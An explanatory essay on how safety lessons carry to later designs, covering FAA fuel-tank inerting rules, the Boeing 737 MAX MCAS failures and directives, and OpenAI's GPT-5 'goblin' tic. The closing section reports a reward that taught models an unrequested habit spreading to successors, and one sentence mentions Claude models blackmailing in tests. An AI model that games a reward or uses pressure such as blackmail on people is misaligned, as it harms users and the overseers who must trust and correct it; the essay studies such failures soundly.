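The FAA's *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2004) moved the airlines' deadline for the new maintenance programmes from December 2004 to December 2008, more than 12 years after the crash.

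The reviews also missed hazards. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) describes several. A screw in an A320 fuel pump could come loose, fall into the electrical windings and leave a hole through which burning vapour could reach the tank. Mechanics left a cover off a Boeing 777, which then flew for more than 30 days with an opening between the centre tank and the wheel well, where the brakes get hot enough to ignite vapour.

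Some of the fixes also failed. In May 2006 a wing tank of a Boeing 727 exploded on the ground in Bangalore, although mechanics had fitted Teflon sleeves to stop the pump wires from sparking. Early evidence suggested that the modification had made the sleeves wear out too soon. A new pump designed to the strictest requirements of 2001 also produced a spark in a certification test. The FAA concluded that it was "unlikely to identify and eradicate all possible sources of ignition" and that it also had to deal with the fuel vapour.

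### Replacing the oxygen

Air is about 21 percent oxygen. An inerting system lowers this share in the space above the fuel until a spark can no longer start an explosion. It takes compressed air from the engines and passes it through an air separation module, which removes part of the oxygen. The remaining nitrogen-enriched air flows into the tank and displaces the ordinary air.

Military aircraft already had such systems, which kept oxygen at or below 9 percent to protect tanks from incendiary bullets. In the late 1990s an advisory committee judged them too heavy, complicated, unreliable and costly for airliners. But FAA tests showed that 12 percent at sea level was low enough to prevent ignition by an airliner's own faults or by lightning. The agency also found that the separation modules worked well at the relatively low pressure of the air from the engines. These findings made a smaller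 system possible. The FAA put the weight of a 737 retrofit kit at 84 pounds.

Engineers also had to modify the vents, because in flight tests on a 737, pressure differences between the wing tips pushed fresh air through the tank and diluted the nitrogen.

The 2008 rule limits how much of the time a tank may be flammable but does not prescribe how to meet that limit. A manufacturer simulates many flights, varying the air temperature, the length of the flight and the temperature at which the fuel gives off ignitable vapour. The tank's flammability exposure is the average share of time, on the ground and in the air, during which the vapour could ignite. The FAA estimated this at 12 to 24 percent for heated centre tanks. Airbus estimated 8 to 12 percent for its own aircraft, but the FAA said the company had not submitted a validated analysis.

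In a new design, a tank that lies at least partly within the fuselage and normally empties in flight may have an average flammability exposure of at most 3 percent. The same limit also applies to time on the ground and in the climb on days warmer than 27°C. All three explosions in heated centre tanks had happened in such weather, on the ground or soon after take-off. Without inerting, a heated tank is flammable for about half of a warm-day climb, and the FAA expected a compliant inerting system to cut this to less than 0.5 percent.

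For other tanks in new designs, the limit is 3 percent or the exposure of a conventional unheated aluminium wing tank, whichever is greater. Such wing tanks cool quickly in flight and have a good safety record with the fuel airlines now use. For existing aircraft, the FAA set the threshold for action at 7 percent.

### Who had to retrofit, and by when

The FAA gave manufacturers two years to design the modifications. The table shows the main requirements for American-registered airliners with high-flammability tanks.

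| Aircraft | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Passenger aircraft built from 1992 onwards | Half of each airline's affected fleet modified within six years of the rule taking effect, and all of it within nine |
| Passenger aircraft built before 1992 | No duty on the manufacturer to design a retrofit, but no passenger service after the airline's final deadline without one |
| Existing cargo aircraft | No retrofit |
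| Passenger aircraft converted to cargo use | Any system already installed must stay in operation |
| New passenger and cargo aircraft of existing types | Protection installed during production, with a ban on operating aircraft built after September 2010 without it |

The final deadline fell in late 2017, 21 years after the crash. An airline could get one more year by using cooled air from the terminal at the gate, which kept the air conditioning units from heating the tank. The rule did not apply to private operators. EASA had agreed to require the systems on new aircraft but had not yet decided whether to require retrofits.

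An association of the victims' families and several members of the public objected that this would take too long. In March 2001 the centre tank of a Thai Airways 737 had exploded at the gate in Bangkok, killing a flight attendant. Inerting had been on the NTSB's list of most wanted safety improvements since 2002, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety*. The airlines' trade association wanted more time, so that airlines could do the work on every aircraft during a scheduled heavy check. The FAA replied to the families that a shorter schedule would raise costs and make design errors more likely.

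The cargo exemption was also controversial. FedEx argued that money for safety is limited and that the benefits did not justify the cost. The NTSB and pilots' unions pointed out that freighters use airports in densely populated areas, so an explosion could kill people on the ground. The FAA said it had no new data to justify a retrofit.

### One and a half explosions

The FAA expected heated-tank aircraft to suffer one explosion per 100 million flight hours if nobody took further action. Passenger aircraft with the new systems would fly about 303 million hours by 2042, which implies three explosions. The FAA assumed that SFAR 88 would prevent half of them, leaving about 1.5 for the flammability rule to prevent.

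The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $1,012 million and bring benefits worth $657 million, discounting future amounts at 7 percent a year and valuing each life saved at $5.5 million. It calculated a 26 percent chance that the benefits would exceed the costs. It adopted the rule anyway, arguing that such accidents are rare but catastrophic and that a practical solution existed. Preventing a single in-flight explosion with 190 people on board by 2012 would have covered the cost.

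Airbus and the airlines' association thought SFAR 88 would work much better than the FAA assumed. The association estimated that it would be 90 percent effective, and most critics of the FAA's original accident rate preferred a rate of one explosion per 140 million hours. If both figures are right, the rule would prevent only about 0.2 explosions. But the lower accident rate includes years in which the work on ignition sources had already made tanks safer, so combining the two figures counts part of that improvement twice.

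The assumed 50 percent is harder to assess. Sandia National Laboratories considered it reasonable, and the airlines' association submitted no data for its higher figure. At 25 percent, the rule would nearly pay for itself, with benefits of $989 million. The true percentage depends on how many ignition sources the reviews missed, which nobody could count. The hazards discovered after 2001 are good evidence against 90 percent, but they don't show that 50 percent is correct.

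The two sides also disagreed about the price. The FAA estimated that a retrofit would initially cost $110,000 to $250,000 per aircraft, based on a kit from a group of suppliers that included United Airlines. Cathay Pacific cited EASA figures of $600,000 to about $1 million for an Airbus.

### From the 747 to the 787

BAE Systems suggested limiting the response to directives for the 737 and 747, since these were the types whose heated tanks had exploded. The FAA refused because Airbus aircraft had similar features, including air conditioning equipment under the centre tank and fuel gauge wires alongside high-energy wires.

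A directive also binds only the designs it names, so it does not apply to a new type even if the drawings repeat the old mistake. The new type is protected only if the lesson has become part of the certification standards, the authority's guidance, special conditions or the manufacturer's own practice. (An AI developer's training recipe and test suite might do the same for successor models.)

Certification standards are the most dependable of these, because a new type must meet them to be approved. In 2001 the FAA amended section 25.981 to require manufacturers to minimise flammability as well as prevent ignition, and the 2008 rule added the numerical limits.

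Guidance, such as the FAA's advisory circulars, describes acceptable ways of meeting a standard but is not binding. EASA and Boeing wanted the method for calculating flammability moved from the rule to a circular. The FAA kept it in the rule because manufacturers using different methods could otherwise get different results for similar tanks.

Special conditions are requirements that an authority writes for a particular design with features that the general standards do not adequately cover. The FAA published special conditions for inerting systems on the 737 and 747 in 2005, three years before the general rule. These conditions were nearly identical to the rule the FAA was proposing, and because they were public, Airbus could use them to develop its own system.

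Boeing had committed to installing inerting systems on all its future production aircraft whether or not the FAA required them. But without the rule, airlines could have switched the systems off.

The Boeing 787 is a good test because its wing tanks are made of composite material, which insulates the fuel, so they do not cool in flight as the 747's aluminium tanks do. An order about the 747's wiring or air conditioning would not have dealt with this, but the amended standard applied to flammability whatever its cause. Boeing included a nitrogen system meant to make the wing tanks less flammable than conventional aluminium ones. The FAA left the 787 out of its cost calculation for the 2008 rule because existing certification requirements already obliged Boeing to install such a system. The lesson of flight 800 had therefore reached a later type before it carried passengers, though Boeing might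 have installed the system anyway, given its voluntary commitment.

The FAA expected 2,290 new passenger aircraft of existing types with heated centre tanks to enter American service between 2009 and 2017. Amending the standard for new designs would not have covered these aircraft, but a separate requirement for new production did. In general, though, a derivative design can keep some of the older standards under which the authority approved the original type.

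## The Boeing 737 MAX: a derivative design and an inadequate first directive

The Boeing 737 MAX is a derivative design that kept some of the older standards. On 8 March 2017 the FAA approved the first version, the 737-8, by amending a type certificate from 1967. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. After the first crash the FAA issued a directive, but it changed only the pilots' instructions.

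### Which standards a changed aircraft must meet

The changed product rule, section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, determines which standards apply to a derivative. The FAA tightened it in 2000 because manufacturers were designing fewer entirely new products and making more changes to approved ones, as its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) explains. According to the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. The rest of the aircraft can stay as it was. The rule originally referred to the whole "changed product", but the FAA narrowed the wording in 2012. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says the new wording matched the agency's original intent and its practice all along.

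The rule also has exceptions that let a manufacturer use an earlier version of a standard. The FAA can allow this if the change as a whole is not significant, or for parts the change does not affect. It can also allow it for an affected part if meeting the newer standard would add little to safety or be impractical. A change always counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.

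Section 25.1322, on alerts to the crew, is one of the newer requirements that the MAX did not have to meet in full. The previous generation of 737s had met a 1977 version, which mainly specified the colours of warning lights. The newer version requires alerts that help pilots identify a problem and decide what to do. Urgent alerts must attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and pilots must be able to silence false alerts. According to slides in a hearing record from the House Transportation Committee (2020), Boeing proposed an exception in June 2013 from five subparagraphs, including the one on silencing false alerts, arguing that compliance was impractical.

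The hearing record also describes a dispute about an older part of the design. A single loop of cable moves the 737's rudder and runs through the area that fragments of a bursting engine could hit. In 1997 the FAA accepted this on the 737-700 solely because the aircraft was a modification of an approved type, and warned Boeing that new engines would reopen the question. The MAX had new engines, and in February 2015 the FAA told Boeing that the company had still not shown that the design minimised the danger. The FAA also asked why solutions that other airliners had used since the 1990s would be impractical on the MAX.

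### How MCAS worked

The MAX's larger engines tended to pitch its nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Certification standards require the pilot to feel enough resistance in the control column as the aircraft approaches a stall, and the MAX provided too little.

Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes it as part of the speed trim system. MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

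Boeing first intended MCAS for steep, tightening turns, but during flight tests extended it to level flight near a stall. An early simulator test used a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees. The final limit was 2.5 degrees per activation, which took about nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only the one connected to the active flight control computer. The two computers alternated from flight to flight, so a faulty sensor could affect MCAS on one flight and not on the next. If the active sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight.

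The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control columns, but this also reset the system. If the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS activated again. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots moved it back by only 1.5, it would be 3 degrees out of position after three cycles, more than a single activation could cause. Boeing acknowledged in its slides of 15 November 2018 that repeated cycles could move the stabiliser too far for pilots to counter by pulling on the column.

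Pulling back on a 737's control column normally stops the stabiliser from trimming the nose down. Boeing had bypassed this protection for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling back. The remaining way to stop MCAS was a pair of cutout switches between the pilots' seats, which disconnect the electric trim.

Boeing had judged repeated false activations to be no worse than a single one. It had also finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before expanding MCAS, and did not repeat it afterwards. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that neither decision had broken any rule, and the FAA agreed in a draft report in early 2019. But the House Transportation Committee's staff concluded that the rules were inadequate if an aircraft type that met them could crash twice in five months.

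### What pilots knew

Boeing counted on pilots to stop a false MCAS activation. FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In a simulator in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation, and called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee reported that Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having told the FAA.

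Airline pilots had even less information. In March 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the following January MCAS also disappeared from the FAA's report on pilot training. The stated reason was to avoid confusing pilots with unnecessary information. That is reasonable for most airliner software, but MCAS could move the largest control surface on the tail without a command, and pilots had to counteract it within seconds if it failed.

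### Lion Air 610 and the first directive

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing soon issued a bulletin for pilots, and on 7 November the FAA followed with *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018). The directive correctly stated that one false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash. It required airlines to add a procedure for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, but left the sensor and the software unchanged.

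The directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA had included the name in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information, and most MAX pilots first learned that it existed then.

At a meeting on 27 November, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the certified design consisted of "the system and the pilot working together". A union official objected that the Lion Air crew had not known about MCAS. Boeing expected to finish a software fix in about six weeks.

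The FAA also regarded the procedure as a temporary measure. Its Administrator, Stephen Dickson, later wrote to the committee's chair that the agency had decided by 7 November to require a design change. The new software was not ready, so the FAA chose to rely on the pilots rather than ground the aircraft. Boeing kept delivering MAXs with the old software, and the worldwide fleet grew by nearly 150 aircraft, to 387, before the second crash.

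### Why the procedure failed

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had used the cutout switches, but MCAS had already tilted the stabiliser, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn it back with the hand wheel. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

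The procedure could work only if the pilots recognised the problem early, and the failed sensor made this harder. According to Boeing's slides in the House Transportation Committee's hearing record, the same false reading could set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It could also make the column heavier to pull and trigger a message that the airspeed indicators disagreed. A crew might therefore spend the first seconds on a stall or a speed problem that did not exist.

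Telling pilots about MCAS would have helped them understand the repeated stabiliser movements, but it would not have made the hand wheel easier to turn. Both crews might still have had to deal with several alarms and a moving stabiliser at low altitude. The directive protected an aircraft only if its crew could carry out the procedure in time.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March.

### The December 2018 risk calculation

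Between the two crashes, the FAA calculated how many more MAXs might be lost. It used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the National Academies' *Overview of TARAM* describes as a way to put a number on the risk when a safety problem appears in a fleet. With the variables listed in the FAA's *TARAM Handbook*, the calculation can be written as:

N = F × CP × (Σ × U × T)

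N is the expected number of fatal accidents. F is how often the fault occurs per flight hour, and CP, the conditional probability, is the chance that it then causes a fatal accident. The brackets contain the future flight hours, calculated as the number of aircraft (Σ) times the hours each one flies in a year (U) times the number of years (T). Analysts can count flights instead of hours.

The FAA expected a fleet of 4,800 MAXs. It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds, according to *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019). If every incorrect reaction led to a crash, the conditional probability (CP) of a crash was therefore 0.01. *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (Marco Eagle, 2019) reported that the analysis, dated 3 December, estimated 15.4 fatal accidents over the fleet's life.

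Dividing 15.4 by 0.01 gives 1,540 false activations, or about one for every three aircraft. If each MAX flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet will fly 432 million hours, with one false activation about every 280,000 hours. Crews will handle about 1,525 of these activations, and the other 15 will end in crashes.

The FAA expected 2,921 deaths, or about 190 per crash, including some people on the ground. The committee's staff put the fleet's life at 30 years, which implies a crash every two years. Marco Eagle gives 45 years, which implies a crash every three. In either case, the result far exceeded the FAA's threshold of 0.02, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

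The estimate assumed that the emergency directive was in force. The directive could not affect how often a sensor failed or how much the fleet flew, so it could lower the risk only through CP. The assumption that one crew in 100 would fail was therefore also an assumption about how well the directive worked.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, doubling the share of crews that fail doubles the number of crashes. The table varies only that share and keeps the FAA's other figures. The last column applies the average crash rate over a 30-year life to a fleet of 387 aircraft for seven months. That is roughly the time from the analysis until July 2019, when the FAA expected Boeing's correction.

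| Crews that fail to respond correctly | Fatal accidents over the fleet's life | Expected fatal accidents before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.024 |
| 1 in 20 | 77 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.2 |

The last column helps explain why the FAA let the MAX keep flying. On that column's assumption, the chance of another crash before July was only about one in 40. In the form they prepared for the agency's review board on 11 December, FAA staff judged the risk low enough for the aircraft to keep flying until airlines had installed the correction. FlightGlobal reported that Dickson told CNBC the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly to require a fix. Boeing said its own calculation agreed with the FAA's.

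But if half of all crews failed, a second crash before the correction was more likely than not. The FAA had little basis for ruling this out, because the one-in-100 figure was a judgement about how pilots would react and the agency did not have the result of Boeing's simulator test. One slow pilot does not establish a rate, but this one was a professional test pilot in a simulator, and his result was a good reason to test more crews before relying on the figure.

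Flight 302 crashed just over three months after the analysis, which suggests that the estimate was much too low. The crash does not show which term in the estimate was wrong, because sensors might also have failed more often than the FAA assumed.

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) identifies a more general problem. Risk analysts can multiply the probabilities of two events only if the events are independent. If one failure makes another more likely, they have to use the second failure's higher, conditional probability. On the MAX, the sensor that triggered MCAS could also set off the alarms that distracted the pilots, so the chance of a wrong response was probably higher than it would have been for a runaway stabiliser alone.

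The National Academies also found that the FAA's guidance for such decisions uses only a single best estimate of the risk. If the FAA's review board had seen that the chance of a crash before July might be anywhere from 2 percent to more than 50 percent, it would have had a stronger reason to ground the fleet or order simulator tests immediately.

Dickson told Congress in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the analysis. He later wrote that the agency had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. The committee's staff considered these statements contradictory. The formal investigation took another year, but the FAA did not need its conclusion to recognise an unsafe design. The agency's directive had already described the fault.

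### What the second directive required

In November 2020, after 20 months of grounding, the FAA replaced the emergency directive with directive 2020-24-02. The table shows the six required actions listed by the FAA (2022) and the purpose of each.

| Required action | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Install new flight control computer software | Compare both angle-of-attack sensors, stop repeated activations and limit how far MCAS can move the stabiliser |
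| Revise the flight manual | Give crews new and corrected procedures |
| Install new display software | Make the alert for disagreeing sensors work on every aircraft |
| Reroute the stabiliser trim wires | Keep a short circuit between wires from moving the stabiliser |
| Test the angle-of-attack sensor system | Confirm that the sensors give correct readings |
| Make an operational readiness flight | Check the aircraft in the air before passengers board |

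The new software addressed the three main faults that the FAA (2022) identified in MCAS: the system relied on a single sensor, could reset and repeat its commands, and could move the stabiliser too far. As a result, a false reading from one sensor could no longer make the aircraft uncontrollable, even if the pilots were slow to react.

The other items addressed problems that the first directive had left out. The alert for disagreeing sensors had not worked on most MAXs, and neither this problem nor the wiring had anything to do with the pilots' procedure. The FAA applied the new directive to fewer aircraft than the old one, presumably because Boeing was now building the changes into new MAXs.

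Airlines could carry out the emergency directive quickly because they only had to amend a manual, while the redesign took far longer than the six weeks Boeing had predicted. If the FAA had required new software from the start, the MAX would still have been out of service for most of that time. A grounding in November 2018 would have affected about 240 aircraft instead of 387, and flight 302 would have used a different type of aircraft. The FAA would have had to justify the grounding after a single accident, when the investigation had barely begun, but it already had Boeing's finding that one false reading could lead to a crash.

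### The 2020 certification law

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including new software that can control an aircraft without a command from the crew. It also barred the FAA, starting two years later, from approving an airliner without a modern system for ranking and displaying alerts. This would have ended the 737's exception for versions still awaiting approval.

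When the deadline arrived, the MAX 7 and MAX 10 had still not been certified. Congress exempted them so that the MAX family could keep one cockpit design, but it required additional safety improvements, including a way to silence a false stall warning. Boeing must also provide these improvements for MAXs already in service.

The law also led to the National Academies' review of the FAA's risk method. The Columbian reported that the review made 13 recommendations and that the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the reviewers. The changed product rule kept its exceptions, so as of August 2026 the FAA can still accept an older standard if meeting the newer one is impractical.

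The disclosure requirement addresses the failure to tell regulators and pilots about MCAS more directly than a ban on derivatives would. But the requirement depends on manufacturers recognising which systems are critical. Boeing had not treated repeated MCAS activation as more dangerous than a single activation, so it might have disclosed the software and still understated the risk.

### The case for derivatives

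Boeing had safety arguments for keeping the old alerts. In its 2013 slides, it counted 6,400 Boeing 737s in service and more than 75,000 pilots trained on their alerting system. It planned to build another 2,000 of the previous generation before the MAX, and expected some to fly until 2050. Many pilots would therefore switch between old and new 737s. If a light or sound meant different things in each, a pilot might respond as if flying the other one. In its guidance, the FAA also advised manufacturers to keep new alerts compatible with an existing cockpit.

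Long service also exposes faults that tests miss, and a derivative can inherit the corrections, as later 737s did with the redesigned rudder controls. A completely new airliner would have avoided the 737's old compromises, but many of its parts would have had no service record.

Captain Daniel Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, testified that Boeing had designed the MAX to feel like earlier 737s so that airlines would spend less on training. In his account, this goal led Boeing to add MCAS, a system that was unfamiliar to pilots.

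A manufacturer can rely on a part's service record only while the part and the conditions around it stay the same. The 737's runaway stabiliser procedure was decades old, but MCAS changed the failure that the procedure had to address. The stabiliser now moved, stopped and started again, and pulling on the column no longer stopped it. Pilots who knew the older 737s well had reason to expect a runaway stabiliser to move continuously and to stop when they pulled on the column.

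## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models: a fault passed to successors

After the first MAX crash, the FAA changed the pilots' instructions because the new software was not ready. In April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, treated a far less serious fault in a similar way. Its latest model, GPT-5.5, kept mentioning goblins, so the company added a written instruction not to mention them. OpenAI had found the cause by then, but only after it had started training the model.

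The habit goes back at least to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI launched in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as figures of speech from then on. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". In Techflie's blog post *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), the model offers one user "an even shorter goblin version" of its answer. Such phrases are harmless, but OpenAI followed them through several models and published its findings.

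### The increase from model to model

Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Both had become more common, but the increases did not look alarming at the time, and OpenAI did not look for the cause until GPT-5.4 used the words much more often.

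The table shows the published measurements. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, which took them from a chart in OpenAI's post. "Default" is ChatGPT with no personality selected, and the other names are personalities users could select.

| Model | Comparison | Change in mentions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT before the launch | "Goblin" up 175%, "gremlin" up 52% |
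| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2, by personality | Nerdy up 3,881%, Quirky up 737%, Friendly up 265%, Default up 64%; Efficient and Professional down |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | A further increase, even compared with GPT-5.4 without Nerdy |

These percentages use different baselines, so multiplying them would not give the total increase. They also show only relative change. "Goblin" became 40 times as common under Nerdy, but a rare word can increase that much and still appear in few answers.

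Techflie reports that Arena.ai, a website that evaluates AI models, also found more mentions of goblins, gremlins and trolls in GPT-5.5's answers. The increase was clearest when the model was not in its high-thinking mode, which makes it reason longer before answering.

### A reward meant for one personality

A ChatGPT personality comes largely from a system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. In the prompt for the Nerdy personality, OpenAI asked for a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The model's weights are the same whichever personality the user selects.

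OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train its models to follow these prompts well. The model writes many answers, a reward signal scores them, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose two answers correctly explain why a program is slow, but one blames a memory leak and the other a memory goblin. If the goblin answer regularly scores a little higher, the model will learn to write about goblins, even though nobody asked for them.

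OpenAI first suspected the Nerdy personality because it accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word almost 80 times as often as other responses. An internet trend would have spread the word more evenly across ChatGPT's responses.

A playful prompt could have produced some of this difference without any fault in training. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Because the task was the same, differences in subject could not explain the result. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured answers with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

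OpenAI does not explain why the reward had this bias. Commenters on *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, pointed out that programmers and aircrew have long blamed gremlins for unexplained faults. A reward for nerdy language might have favored mentions of such creatures for that reason, but this is a guess.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To check whether the habit had spread further, OpenAI tracked mentions both with and without that prompt during training. They rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt rose from 100 to 400 per 10,000 answers, mentions without it might rise from 5 to nearly 20. Training on Nerdy answers changes weights that the model uses for all its answers, and nothing in the method confines the effect to one prompt.

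Reusing the model's answers probably made the habit stronger. Developers often follow or combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If an earlier model wrote some of the examples, the new one also learns to imitate its tics. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
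3. The model produces more answers with goblins during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to mention goblins.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

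These examples could plausibly have passed the habit to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never offered with the Nerdy personality. A reward directly affects only the models trained with it, but developers can save the answers it encouraged and use them to train the next model.

The evidence for the spread is good but incomplete. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the Nerdy reward. The traffic figures also don't fully match the training figures. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, but in traffic between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 they rose by 3,881 percent under Nerdy and only 64 percent under Default. Different users and subjects, or the rest of the training, might account for some of that gap, but OpenAI does not explain it.

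*Goblin mode 24 hours later* reports a small test that appeared to contradict the idea of a training fault. Its author asked five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, several short questions ten times each. When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. The three newest models did not mention goblins when asked an open question about fantasy and adventure. The author thought the habit was probably a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes brought out.

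But most of these questions asked for a single word, while users had complained about metaphors in longer answers. The author had also set the models to reason at length, a setting in which Arena.ai found the increase less noticeable. Ten runs are also few. A model that mentioned goblins in one answer out of ten would mention none in ten tries about a third of the time. OpenAI's figures are better evidence of how often the habit occurred because they come from its own traffic and training runs, but outsiders cannot check them.

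### Four fixes and what each one reached

OpenAI took four measures, which affected different models and users.

| Fix | What it reached | What it left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 | ChatGPT users who had selected Nerdy | The weights of existing models, and goblins under other prompts |
| Removing the reward that favoured creatures | Models trained without it from then on | Models already trained with it, and answers already saved as examples |
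| Filtering training data that contained creature words | Models trained on the filtered data | Models that had already learned from the unfiltered data |
| Adding an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex, as long as the instruction was present | The weights, and GPT-5.5 in other products |

Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped quickly after OpenAI retired Nerdy, with no change to the model itself. They dropped because users could no longer select the prompt that most often brought out the habit.

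The second and third measures dealt with the cause. They resemble terminating action on an aircraft, except that they protect only models trained afterwards, not those already in use.

OpenAI traced the habit to the Nerdy reward only after launching GPT-5.4. It had already begun training GPT-5.5, so that model could not benefit fully from the discovery. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed the goblin habit. OpenAI could have delayed the release to train it out. It does not say whether it considered this, but adding a few words to a prompt was certainly quicker, and the fault was only one of style.

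Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the instruction, which barred the model from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Codex's instructions for GPT-5.5 were more than 3,500 words long and included the ban more than once, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026). OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April, the day after Wired reported the ban.

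The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* fairly calls the instruction a workaround. The model receives it at the start of its work, and it makes mentions of goblins less likely without changing the weights. OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who wanted to "let the creatures run free". An aircraft repair might also be undone if a mechanic refitted an old part years later, but a Codex user could bring back the old behaviour in seconds.

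The instruction also did not help people who used the model in programs that lacked it. In Gizmodo's *Never talk about goblins*, Google employee Barron Roth shows logs from agents running on GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a separate program. At least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a day, apparently as a word for "thing". Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, partly confirmed that this problem led to the ban.

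A prompt can have side effects too. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* reports that GPT-5.5, asked ten times whether goblins were good or bad, answered "bad" every time without the Codex prompt and "good" every time with it. GPT-5.4 went from two "good" answers to ten. The ban was only a small part of that prompt, so the test does not show which words caused the change. It does show that a developer who adds an instruction needs to check more than the behaviour it is meant to correct.

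### After GPT-5.5

On 6 August 2026, 14 weeks after explaining the goblin habit, OpenAI announced that new models would replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). If filtering the data and correcting the reward worked, the new models should mention fewer creatures.

It is unclear whether they do. OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, and there seems to be no published count of goblins for GPT-5.6 or any later model. The closest evidence is in OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Using GPT-6*, which covers the later models. It warns that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship since September 2026, "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and suggests a prompt to suppress stock words such as "delve" and "leverage", so verbal tics in general have clearly not gone away. None of the listed words is a creature, which is weak evidence that the goblins have become rare, since OpenAI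 would have had reason to list them if they were still a common complaint.

OpenAI's newer models still share training methods. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained these two cheaper models with methods similar to Astra's to give them Astra's strengths. A fault in a shared reward or dataset could reach all three in the same way. Anthropic's work on blackmail in tests of its Claude models suggests that a correction can also pass from one model to the next.

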